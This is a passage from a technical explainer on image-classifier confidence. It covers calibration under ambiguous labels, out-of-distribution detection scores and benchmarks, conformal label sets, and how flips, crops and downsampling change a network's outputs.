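The 50.4% probably overstates how many pictures are ambiguous, because one accidental click among 51 breaks unanimity. If each person clicked a wrong label by accident 2% of the time, only 0.98^51, or 35.7%, of clear pictures would get a unanimous vote, which matches the share observed. Accidents can't explain all the disagreement, since the dissenting votes tended to go to related classes, such as "horse" for a deer. The FER+ figures are less affected by this problem because each picture got at most ten votes. Eight networks can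 also agree on a top label without being confident, since each might have given it only 55%. The correlations largely avoid both problems and are the better evidence.

### Calibrating to the majority or to the spread

If 70% of people call a picture a cat, the ideal confidence in "cat" depends on what counts as right. It is 100% if the right answer is the majority label, and 70% if the right answer is whatever a randomly chosen person says.

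Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that temperature scaling can improve calibration against majority labels while worsening it against the distribution of annotators' labels. They generated points in three clusters, two with clear labels and one where 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another. They then trained a small network on the majority labels and fitted a temperature to the same kind of labels. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raised the network's confidence. The ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25 to 1.11 points, which on its own would suggest that the correction had worked, but the ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26 to 9.64.

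On CIFAR-10H, a ResNet-50 was overconfident when measured against majority labels, and more overconfident when measured against the full spread of votes. The best temperature was 2.03 for the majority labels and 3.18 for the full spread. If the top two logits differ by 4 and the other labels have negligible probability, the first temperature gives the top label 88% and the second gives it 78%.

Tao and colleagues found that one vote per picture, drawn at random from the annotators, worked as well for fitting the higher temperature as the full distribution of 51 votes. Over many pictures, the random votes include minority answers in the right proportion, whereas majority labels leave them out. But a single temperature still gives an ambiguous picture of a cat and a clear one the same confidence if their logits are the same, so a value that suits one will be wrong for the other.

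### ImageNet pictures with several right labels

A picture can have several defensible labels even when people agree about what it shows. A photograph of a desk may include a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set to allow for this. They used several networks to propose labels for each of the 50,000 pictures, and kept the original label where all the networks agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each proposed label applied.

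The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which got no label. About 29% of the pictures that people had rechecked contained several listed objects or fell under two labels that mean the same thing. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

These labels change a network's measured accuracy, and therefore its measured calibration. A ResNet-50's top label matched the original label for 76.1% of the pictures, but was among the new labels for 82.9%. If its average confidence were 80%, it would look overconfident by about 4 points on the original labels and underconfident by about 3 on the new ones. Part of the change may come from dropping the pictures without a new label, for which any confidence is too high.

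The networks also apparently learned which of several visible objects ImageNet's labelling procedure tended to record. Of the photographs labelled "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Picking at random from the valid labels would match the original label in this class only 29.9% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time.

So even a well-calibrated softmax value gives the chance that a label is the recorded one, which can be far from the chance that the object is in the picture. If "desktop computer" gets 71% for such a photograph, "monitor" can get at most 29%, although a monitor is almost certainly there. Beyer and colleagues found that networks' second and third labels were valid much less often than the first, but far more often than chance. Lower-ranked labels can therefore help in guessing what else the picture shows.

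Later relabelling found even more pictures with several labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each listed object. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 3.8% of the pictures showed no listed object, and 33.3% had more than one valid label, compared with 14.9% in Beyer and colleagues' version and between 11.0% and 21.6% in three others.

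The differences partly reflect how hard people looked. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, including a sock a few dozen pixels wide that was recognisable only from its surroundings. They later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because otherwise the labels depended on each annotator's patience. The estimate that a third of ImageNet pictures have several right answers therefore depends on which objects annotators are asked to label, as does any calibration figure computed from such labels.

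### What 50% and 50% can mean

When two labels get 50% each, the scores alone don't show whether both are right, only one is, or neither. The table gives the chances that a fully informed person might assign:

| Picture | Softmax values | Chance that each label is right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hammer beside a nail | hammer 50%, nail 50% | about 100% each | about 100% |
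| A pair of sunglasses | sunglass 50%, sunglasses 50% | about 100% each | about 100% |
| A blurred animal that is a cat or a dog | cat 50%, dog 50% | 50% each | 100% |
| A kaleidoscope pattern | quilt 50%, velvet 50% | about 0% each | about 0% |

The even split for the sunglasses reflects an arbitrary choice between two names, not doubt about the object, which the network may have recognised perfectly. A sharper photograph of the blurred animal would settle which label is right. Both labels for the pattern are weak guesses, though better supported than the other 998.

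The evidence needed for an even split between two labels depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, two labels get close to 50% each only if both logits are about 10 above all the others, so even "weak" guesses need a large lead over the other labels. With only two classes, no lead is needed, and logits of 0 and 0 give exactly 50% each. A classifier that has to choose between "cat" and "dog" can therefore return an even split because it found no evidence for either.

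Separate sigmoid outputs remove the competition between labels. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with them, its accuracy on the new labels rose from 82.9% to 83.9% in a training run of medium length. But the training pictures still had one label each. If half the photographs of a hammer beside a nail have the label "hammer" and half have "nail", each object counts as absent in half of them, and the sigmoid outputs with the lowest penalty are again 50% and 50%. A network would need training labels that list both objects to reach 100% for both, but Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set.

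Human votes can be just as hard to interpret. In CIFAR-10H, each person could click only one label, so an even split between "cat" and "dog" could mean that half the voters were sure of a cat and half were sure of a dog, or that all of them were guessing. Tao and colleagues mention a companion collection, CIFAR-10S, in which each annotator could spread their answer over several labels. This makes it possible to distinguish one person's doubt from disagreement between people.

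## Confidence as a warning that an image is unlike the training data

A confidence score can help flag unfamiliar images even when it is inaccurate as a probability. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to every photograph of an object on its label list and 60% to every kaleidoscope pattern. The 60% is far too high because no label fits the patterns, but rejecting every image that scores below 75% would still separate the two groups perfectly.

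### Accepting or rejecting by a threshold

Such a rule needs a score and a threshold. If a picture's score reaches the threshold, the program accepts it and shows its label. Otherwise, the program answers "unknown". The score can be the confidence or anything else that tends to be higher for familiar pictures, such as how consistently the network labels flipped and cropped copies of the picture. Builders often set the threshold so that the program accepts 95% of familiar test pictures, which they can do without any unfamiliar pictures. The share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts depends on the network and the pictures.

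The standard baseline for this kind of detection comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used nothing but the largest softmax value and measured how well it separated familiar test pictures from noise and from real images of other things:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean confidence on them |
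|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten characters from other scripts | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Grey photographs | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |

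The two right-hand columns measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The MNIST network gave noise an average confidence of 91%, yet a random digit still scored higher than a random noise image 90% of the time, because the network gave most digits even higher confidence. A builder needs to know this before choosing a threshold. With an average of 91%, at least 82% of the noise images must have scored above 50%, so a threshold of 50% would have accepted them.

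Low confidence also has more than one cause. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that digits the MNIST network labelled wrongly had an average confidence of 86%, the same average as characters from other scripts. A picture rejected for low confidence may therefore show a badly written 4 or something that isn't a digit. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

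### Scores that keep the level of the logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so researchers have tried scores that keep it. The maximum-logit score is simply the highest logit. The energy score combines all the logits:

energy score = ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Some papers use the opposite sign and call the result the free energy, in which case low values indicate familiar pictures. Three sets of logits with identical softmax values show what the two scores recover:

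| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 11, 10) | 66.5% | 12 | 12.41 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 2 | 2.41 |
| (−8, −9, −10) | 66.5% | −8 | −7.59 |

The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, and this difference is −0.41 in every row. The energy score is at least as high as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most ln(K), where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, ln(K) is 6.9.

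Within that range, the maximum logit and the energy score can behave quite differently. If all 1,000 logits are 0, the maximum logit is 0 and the energy score is 6.91. If one logit rises to 5, the maximum logit also rises to 5, but the energy score rises only to 7.05. The energy score changes little when a single class stands out moderately, because the other 999 terms make up most of the sum.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) give an example from a real network in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. Two CIFAR-100 pictures received confidences of 100% and 99.8%, but their energy scores were 32.49 and 14.08. The network labelled the first picture correctly but ranked the correct label for the second 27th. Both pictures came from the network's own test set, so the example shows that the level of the logits can reveal a mistake, but not that it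 can reveal an unfamiliar picture.

They also offer a theoretical reason to trust the energy score. If we define every possible picture's probability as proportional to the exponential of its energy score, a low score means a rare picture. But this definition doesn't make the probability accurate. Adding 10 to all the logits for a kaleidoscope pattern would make the pattern about 22,000 times as "common", and training doesn't penalize the same change on a training picture. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the energy score detects unfamiliar pictures.

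### Benchmarks of objects, scenes and patterns

Detection benchmarks usually divide unfamiliar pictures into near and far. *OpenOOD* (2022) calls pictures near if they differ from the training data only in what they show, and far if they also differ visibly in style or domain. For a classifier of everyday objects, a photograph of an object that isn't among its labels would be near, and a handwritten digit would be far.

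ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that this distinction is hard to apply. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, calling the harder sets "near" and the easier ones "far". The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a smaller set that its makers checked by hand. The far group contains plants from the website iNaturalist, the Textures collection, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs.

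The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the logits, while ASH removes most small features and adjusts the rest.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 77.1% | 87.6% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
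| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 89.6% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

Keeping the level of the logits improved the far result on ImageNet by about four points but barely changed the near one. ASH was the best of these scores on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best throughout. Far pictures were sometimes harder than near ones. With plain confidence, a network trained on CIFAR-100 reached 80.3% on the near pictures and 77.8% on the far ones, which were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

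*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) summarises earlier work on methods that detect unfamiliar pictures better than plain confidence does. That work found that many of these methods are somewhat worse than confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones on familiar pictures. A builder who wants to reject both unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers on familiar ones may do better to combine confidence with another score.

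These benchmarks wrongly count some detector responses as errors because some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures contain an object on ImageNet's list. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples of the common test sets and found such an object in 41.6% of the SSB-hard pictures they could judge. If those pictures scored just like ordinary photographs, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard. The true effect is probably smaller, because many of the listed objects are partly hidden or in the background. In SPECIES, a set of photographs of animals, plants and fungi, more than 85% of the pictures counted as misses for a strong detector contained something on ImageNet's list.

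Such test sets can penalise better networks. One picture shows a flying fox in front of some oranges. Oranges are on the list, but flying foxes are not. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above the threshold, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the animal "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as correctly rejecting the picture.

To avoid this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"). They looked at each candidate picture themselves and removed it if any part of a listed object was visible or if they weren't sure. This left 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. On NINCO, many of the eleven detection methods tested did not consistently beat plain confidence across networks. Training on a larger collection first generally helped, especially for methods that use the feature vector, but the kind of pretraining mattered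 a lot. A later set with the same purpose, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Patterns are not much easier to reject than objects. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* reports results for an ordinary ResNet-50 with a confidence threshold that 95% of ImageNet pictures pass. The threshold also accepted 66% of the Textures pictures, compared with 67% of OpenImage-O, 53% of the iNaturalist plants and 72% of a set of pictures of places. Some of the accepted textures show listed objects, but even if every texture picture with a listed object passed, more than half of the others did too. Average confidence was 47% for textures and 80% for ImageNet pictures, but to accept 95% of the ImageNet pictures, the threshold has to be low enough to include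 many uncertain ones, and most textures score above it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that many detectors did poorly on simple synthetic images, particularly detectors that did well on natural photographs. A good result on Textures or NINCO is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on computer-made ornaments.

An unusual picture may still have a correct label. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests, this time counting blurred photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected pictures of listed objects as familiar. All the methods performed much worse. A detector that responds to unusual appearance will reject both a painting of a dog and a kaleidoscope pattern, because neither looks like ImageNet's photographs, but the list includes dog breeds, so the painting may have a correct label.

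### How the mix of images changes what a pass means

Suppose a threshold passes 95% of familiar pictures and 40% of all others. How many of the accepted pictures are unfamiliar depends on what people submit:

| Submitted | Accepted familiar | Accepted unfamiliar | Unfamiliar share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar, 100 unfamiliar | 855 | 40 | about 4% |
| 500 familiar, 500 unfamiliar | 475 | 200 | about 30% |
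| 100 familiar, 900 unfamiliar | 95 | 360 | about 79% |

The network, threshold and AUROC are the same in all three rows. In general, if a fraction u of the submitted pictures is unfamiliar,

unfamiliar share of accepted = (0.40 × u) / (0.40 × u + 0.95 × (1 − u))

The first row could describe an app that people mostly point at ordinary objects, and the last row a website where people upload patterns to see how a classifier labels them. Lowering the unfamiliar share in the last row to 5%, while still accepting 95 of the 100 familiar pictures, would require a detector that passes only about 0.6% of the unfamiliar ones. The ResNet-50 passed 66% of textures, more than a hundred times that limit.

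The share of rejections that are mistakes also changes. In the first row, the program rejects 45 familiar pictures and 60 unfamiliar ones, so 43% of its rejections are mistakes. In the last row, it rejects 5 familiar pictures and 540 unfamiliar ones, so fewer than 1% are mistakes.

AUROC can't show any of this, because it compares one random picture from each group regardless of the groups' sizes. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported average precision, which is the share of accepted pictures that are familiar, averaged over thresholds that accept anywhere from a few to all of the familiar pictures. In one test where only 20% of the images were digits, the AUROC was 91% but average precision was 76%. Average precision would have been different with another mix, so a builder needs an estimate of what users will submit as well as a benchmark score.

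### Training with examples of other things

The methods so far take a trained network as it is. Another approach is to teach the network during training how to handle things that aren't on its list of labels. The simplest version adds a background class, one extra label for all of them. This class must cover an endless variety of things, so the weighted sum for "background" has to be the highest for a keyboard, a cloud and a kaleidoscope pattern alike, even when the image shares features with a listed class. If the background class consists of evolved fooling images, for instance, the network may only learn to recognise their style.

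Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the entropic open-set loss, which needs no extra label. For a picture of a listed class, the penalty is the usual one. For a picture of anything else, it is the average over all classes:

penalty = −(ln softmax_1 + ln softmax_2 + … + ln softmax_K) / K

The loss is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With three classes, the loss is 1.10 for an even split and 2.03 for a split of 90%, 5% and 5%. The network can therefore give keyboards and clouds very different feature vectors, as long as none of those vectors produces a higher probability for one listed class than for the others.

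A second version, the Objectosphere loss, also penalises any feature vector length above zero for unlisted things and any length below a chosen minimum for listed ones. This widens a gap that ordinary training already produces. In a small digit network, the average length after ordinary training was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar characters. After training with the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 77 and 2.

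To compare the methods, Dhamija and colleagues set each threshold so that only 1% of the unfamiliar pictures got a listed label. They then counted the familiar pictures that passed with the right label. The digit networks saw handwritten letters as examples of other things, and the CIFAR-10 networks saw half of the CIFAR-100 categories:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar test pictures | Ordinary softmax | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere |
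|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | The other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

The gains were very large for digits and modest for photographs, and on house numbers the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training. The choice of examples also mattered. Digit networks trained with letters could reject photographs, but those trained with photographs could not reject letters. Photographs are so unlike digits that a network can learn to reject them without learning the exact shape of a stroke.

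Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, tried the background class and the entropic loss on full-size photographs. They divided ImageNet classes into three groups: known classes, outliers that the network saw in training, and classes that appeared only in the test. The figures are the shares of known pictures that passed with the right label when 10% of the pictures from unseen classes also passed:

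| Known | Outliers in training | Unseen | Ordinary softmax | Background class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 kinds of dog | Other four-legged animals | Things that aren't animals | 54.9% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| 30 hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 44.3% | 33.9% | 47.6% |
| 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes | 54.0% | 54.3% | 56.8% |

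Both methods learned to reject new pictures of the outlier classes, but most of the benefit disappeared for unseen classes. The entropic loss clearly helped only when the network had to tell dogs from things that aren't animals, and the background class lowered the result in two of the three tests.

Palechor and colleagues also used the outliers to choose when to stop training. An ordinary softmax network stopped after 20 of its 120 rounds reached 66.4% in the dog test, close to the 68.3% that the network trained with the entropic loss reached at its own best stopping point. Even where the entropic loss brought a clear gain, much of the ordinary network's disadvantage seems to have come from the later rounds of training, when it probably grew more confident about everything.

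Training on a large, unrelated collection of outliers, called outlier exposure, has had a similar history. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC on near pictures from 88.0% to 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 88.3% for CIFAR-100. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the AUROC on near pictures rose by only 1.5 points, and on far pictures it fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The CIFAR gains may be somewhat inflated, since the outliers and some of the near test pictures both came from ImageNet, though from different categories. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the method on the full 1,000 classes because it was too hard to find outliers that don't overlap with the test sets.

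If suitable outliers are hard to find, a program can make them. The method in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* aims for pictures that fall between the training examples:

1. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress each training picture into a short code and to turn codes back into pictures.
2. An optimal transport calculation finds the cheapest way to move an even spread of points onto these codes. This divides the space into cells, one for each training picture.
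3. The program picks the tenth of the borders between neighbouring cells at which the two codes point in the most different directions.
4. It mixes the two codes at each of these borders and turns the mixture into a picture, which tends to be a blurry blend of two subjects.

These blends make up half of every training batch, and the network learns to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when it sees one. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 84% to 13%, close to the minimum of 10%, and on CIFAR-100 photographs from 86% to 65%.

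The results on ImageNet are less encouraging. Average confidence on textures fell from 46.5% to 38.8%, but the share of textures that passed the 95% threshold rose from 66.1% to 66.5%. The builder has to reset the threshold for each network, so lower scores for textures don't help if the least certain familiar pictures also get lower scores. The share of iNaturalist plants that passed fell from 52.8% to 49.2%. The error rate on ImageNet itself rose from 23.9% to 26.4%, although the paper concludes that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

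The paper's figures for familiar pictures are also hard to reconcile. Average confidence on ImageNet rose to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%, a gap of 15 points. The paper reports an expected calibration error of only 2.7 points, but this error can't be smaller than the gap if both describe the same answers.

### An "unknown" score from the pattern of logits

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" label to an existing network without requiring any examples of unknown things. Logits for related classes tend to rise together, and OpenMax relies on this pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. A fooling image evolved to be classified as a hammerhead raises the hammerhead logit but leaves the related ones low.

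To set up OpenMax, the builder first averages the logits of the correctly labelled training pictures in each class, which gives a typical list of 1,000 logits for "hammerhead", another for "baseball", and so on. The builder then measures each of those pictures' distance from its class average and fits a statistical curve to the largest distances in each class. The curve converts a new picture's distance from the class average into a probability that the picture is an outlier for that class. OpenMax reduces the new picture's highest logits according to these probabilities, moves the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class, and applies softmax to all 1,001 values.

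Suppose a picture has logits of 12, 2 and 1, which ordinary softmax turns into 99.99% for the first class. If the picture is so far from that class's average that OpenMax removes 90% of the top logit, the first class keeps 1.2 and "unknown" gets 10.8, which softmax turns into 99.97% for "unknown". With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the same reduction would move only 1.8 to "unknown", for a share of about 55%. OpenMax gives "unknown" the largest share when a picture has strong features in an unusual combination, so Bendale and Boult also reject pictures whose highest remaining score is low.

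They tested OpenMax with an AlexNet on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 pictures from 360 categories that ImageNet had dropped. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 correctly than the best softmax threshold. It was very good at rejecting fooling images, including a "baseball" whose score dropped from 100% to zero. But fooling images made up half of the unfamiliar pictures in this test, a far larger share than most users would submit. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found objects from the classifier's list of categories in 26.9% of a sample of pictures from the dropped categories.

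Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to have trouble with unknown things that resemble a listed class, because an unlisted shark raises the logits for the listed sharks, just as a listed one does. The ImageNet results in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues matched this expectation. OpenMax scored 89.3% on far pictures, four points above plain confidence, and 74.8% on near pictures, about a point below it.

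### Label sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction handles doubt differently, by returning a set of labels whose size can vary. Under a few assumptions, it guarantees that the set contains the right label with a probability the builder chooses, such as 90%. This probability is called the coverage.

The builder needs labelled pictures that the network hasn't trained on, called calibration pictures. Suppose there are 99. For each one, the program computes a score for how badly the right label fits, such as 100% minus the label's softmax value. The cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new picture, the program returns every label whose score is no larger than the cutoff.

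If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, the misfit of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but a poor network needs larger sets.

If the cutoff is 80%, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 20%. A picture that scores 40% for "chair" and 35% for "sofa" gets both labels. A kaleidoscope pattern that scores 96% for "quilt" gets only that label, so the answer looks especially certain. A pattern whose scores are spread evenly over 1,000 labels gets an empty set, which is the right result for a picture that fits none of them.

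Other ways of measuring misfit produce a large set of labels when the softmax values are spread evenly. One such measure, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up softmax values, starting with the top label, until the total reaches a cutoff. Akhavan Attar and colleagues found that with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, these sets contained an average of 1.6 labels for 90% coverage, 4.0 for 95% and 39 for 99%.

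They argue that for an unfamiliar picture a set should be either empty or large, and that a small set of wrong labels is the worst outcome. To test this, they calibrated a CIFAR-100 network on its own kind of pictures and gave it photographs of places. Besides APS, they used two related methods, RAPS and SAPS. They also tried a version of each that multiplies the misfit by a factor based on the energy score. These are the average numbers of labels, out of 100, at a coverage of 90%:

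| Method | Familiar pictures | Places | Places, with energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.2 | 6.2 | 86.8 |
| RAPS | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SAPS | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

Without the energy factor, the sets for pictures of places were only slightly larger than those for familiar pictures, so most users wouldn't notice a warning. With it, APS returned nearly the whole list of labels, because a low energy score shrinks the misfit of every label. Suppose the cutoff is 18. The set for a familiar picture with a factor of 20 includes labels with an original misfit of up to 0.9. For an unfamiliar picture with a factor of 5, the limit rises to 3.6, and since the misfit in APS never exceeds 1, the set includes every label. RAPS and SAPS add a penalty for each lower-ranked label, which probably explains why their sets stayed small.

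None of these sets has guaranteed coverage for the places, for two reasons. First, the counting argument holds only if the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures. If the builder calibrates on clear photographs and users send foggy ones, the right labels get lower softmax values than they did during calibration. Their misfits then fall beyond the cutoff more than 10% of the time, and the method puts no upper limit on how often this happens.

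The other reason is that some pictures, such as kaleidoscope patterns, have no right label on the list, so coverage for them is zero even if the program returns all 1,000 labels. If users submit 900 ordinary photographs and 100 patterns, sets with 90% coverage on the photographs contain a right label for 810 of the 1,000 pictures, or 81%. With 100 photographs and 900 patterns, the figure is 9%.

Adding patterns to the calibration pictures doesn't solve this, because the program's sorted list needs the misfit of each picture's right label, and a pattern has no right label. A builder could give the network an "unknown" label and calibrate with patterns that carry it. The guarantee would then cover new patterns from the same source in the same proportion, but not a different style of ornament or a sudden rise in the number of patterns people submit.

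## How flips, rotations and crops change the labels and scores

People often check a label by flipping the picture, or cropping it slightly differently, and running the classifier again to see whether the label stays the same. Flipping a symmetric picture may leave it unchanged, so getting "quilt" twice for the kaleidoscope pattern may not make the label more trustworthy.

### When the flipped picture is the same picture

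Let x be the grid of pixel values and flip(x) its mirror image. If the pattern is perfectly symmetric about its vertical centre line, every pixel equals its partner on the other side, so flip(x) = x. A classifier is normally deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same output. Therefore

classifier(flip(x)) = classifier(x)

for every logit, every percentage and the whole top-k list. This is true of a good network, a bad one and one with random weights. It would also be true if the label were "toilet seat", so the agreement is no evidence for the label.

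The same argument applies to rotations. If a pattern looks the same after a quarter turn and also has a mirror line, its four rotations and their mirror images are all the same grid of numbers. Getting "quilt" for all eight versions is therefore no more evidence for the label than getting it once.

Many kaleidoscope patterns look the same after a turn of 60 degrees, but the turn changes their pixel values. It moves most pixels to points between the pixels of the new grid, so the program has to estimate the new values from neighbouring pixels. On a square grid, only flips, half turns and quarter turns can be exact.

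### How cropping and compression break the symmetry

Flipping a perfectly symmetric picture before giving it to the classifier doesn't change the pixels the classifier receives. But testing programs often flip the picture after cropping and resizing it, when it may no longer be symmetric.

Suppose the symmetric pattern is 256 pixels wide and the network takes a crop 224 pixels wide. Flipping a crop that skips s columns on the left gives the crop that skips 32 − s. A crop that skips 16 columns is centred, so flipping it changes nothing. Flipping a crop that skips 17 gives the crop that skips 15, so the flip test then measures the effect of moving the picture by two pixels. If the pattern were 257 pixels wide, no 224-pixel crop could be centred, and every flip would be equivalent to a shift of at least one pixel.

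Other processing steps preserve the symmetry if it makes no difference whether the flip comes before or after them:

process(flip(x)) = flip(process(x))

For a symmetric picture, the left side of the equation is just process(x), so the processed picture equals its own mirror image. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that two common steps, JPEG compression and demosaicing, fail this condition. In demosaicing, a camera works out three colour values for each pixel from a sensor that records only one. JPEG divides a picture into blocks starting from the top left corner, so any incomplete blocks are at the right and bottom edges.

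People can't see these traces, but a network can use them. Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell Instagram photographs from their mirror images, and it was right on 92% of new images. It often relied on the corners of the picture, where JPEG leaves traces. With random crops, which hide the most obvious traces, it was still right on 80%. Some of the remaining clues were in the subject matter, such as writing and which side of a shirt has the buttons.

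Rounding can also break the symmetry. In *Reflection Invariance*, Henderson and Izquierdo (2018) tested a standard blurring function. With 32-bit numbers, blurring a mirrored picture often gave a slightly different result from mirroring the blurred picture. The two results matched for all their test pictures when they used 64-bit numbers.

### Building mirror symmetry into a network

Most photographs aren't symmetric, so flipping one changes the network's input. Whether the network still returns the same label depends on its design and training.

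A convolutional network can give an image and its mirror image different labels. A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, the row of four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) is dark on the left and bright on the right. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, which gives (1, 1) for the two middle pixels. The mirrored row, (1, 1, 0, 0), gives (−1, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The average output is therefore 1 for the original row and 0 for its mirror image. Another kernel may detect edges that brighten towards the left, but later layers don't have to treat the two kinds of edge alike.

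Dudar and Semenov (2018), in *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks*, prove that kernels with equal outer weights solve this. The kernel (1, 2, 1) gives (1, 3) for the original row and (3, 1) for the mirrored one, and both average 2. If every kernel in a network is symmetric in this way, and the network pools each feature over the whole picture before the final weighted sums, a picture and its mirror image get exactly the same softmax values.

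In Dudar and Semenov's test on CIFAR-10, a small network with kernels that ignore horizontal flips reached 69.7% accuracy, against 68.9% for the same network with ordinary kernels. Accuracy fell to 65.5% when the kernels also ignored vertical flips, and to 58.7% when they ignored quarter turns as well. Dudar and Semenov suspect that a network needs to know which way edges run to work out how they fit together. Some labels also depend on orientation, since a half turn changes a 6 into a 9. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) argues that features should keep enough information about pose to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image.

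For a network with built-in mirror symmetry, the flip test is empty for every picture, symmetric or not.

### Why a shift of one pixel can matter

Convolution should handle shifts better, because it applies the same filters at every position. If an object moves three pixels to the right, the features that detect it move by the same amount, and their average over the picture stays the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that this fails in practice because of downsampling. To save computation, most networks repeatedly discard positions, for example by keeping only every second one.

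Suppose a feature responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of its view. If the network keeps only even positions, the feature responds to an eye at position 40 but misses the same eye at position 41. The network's responses are guaranteed to match exactly only when the shift is a multiple of the total downsampling factor. InceptionResNetV2, a convolutional network from 2016, has a factor of 60, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows the same effect in a network's accuracy, which peaks when the shift matches the spacing of the positions the network keeps and dips in between.

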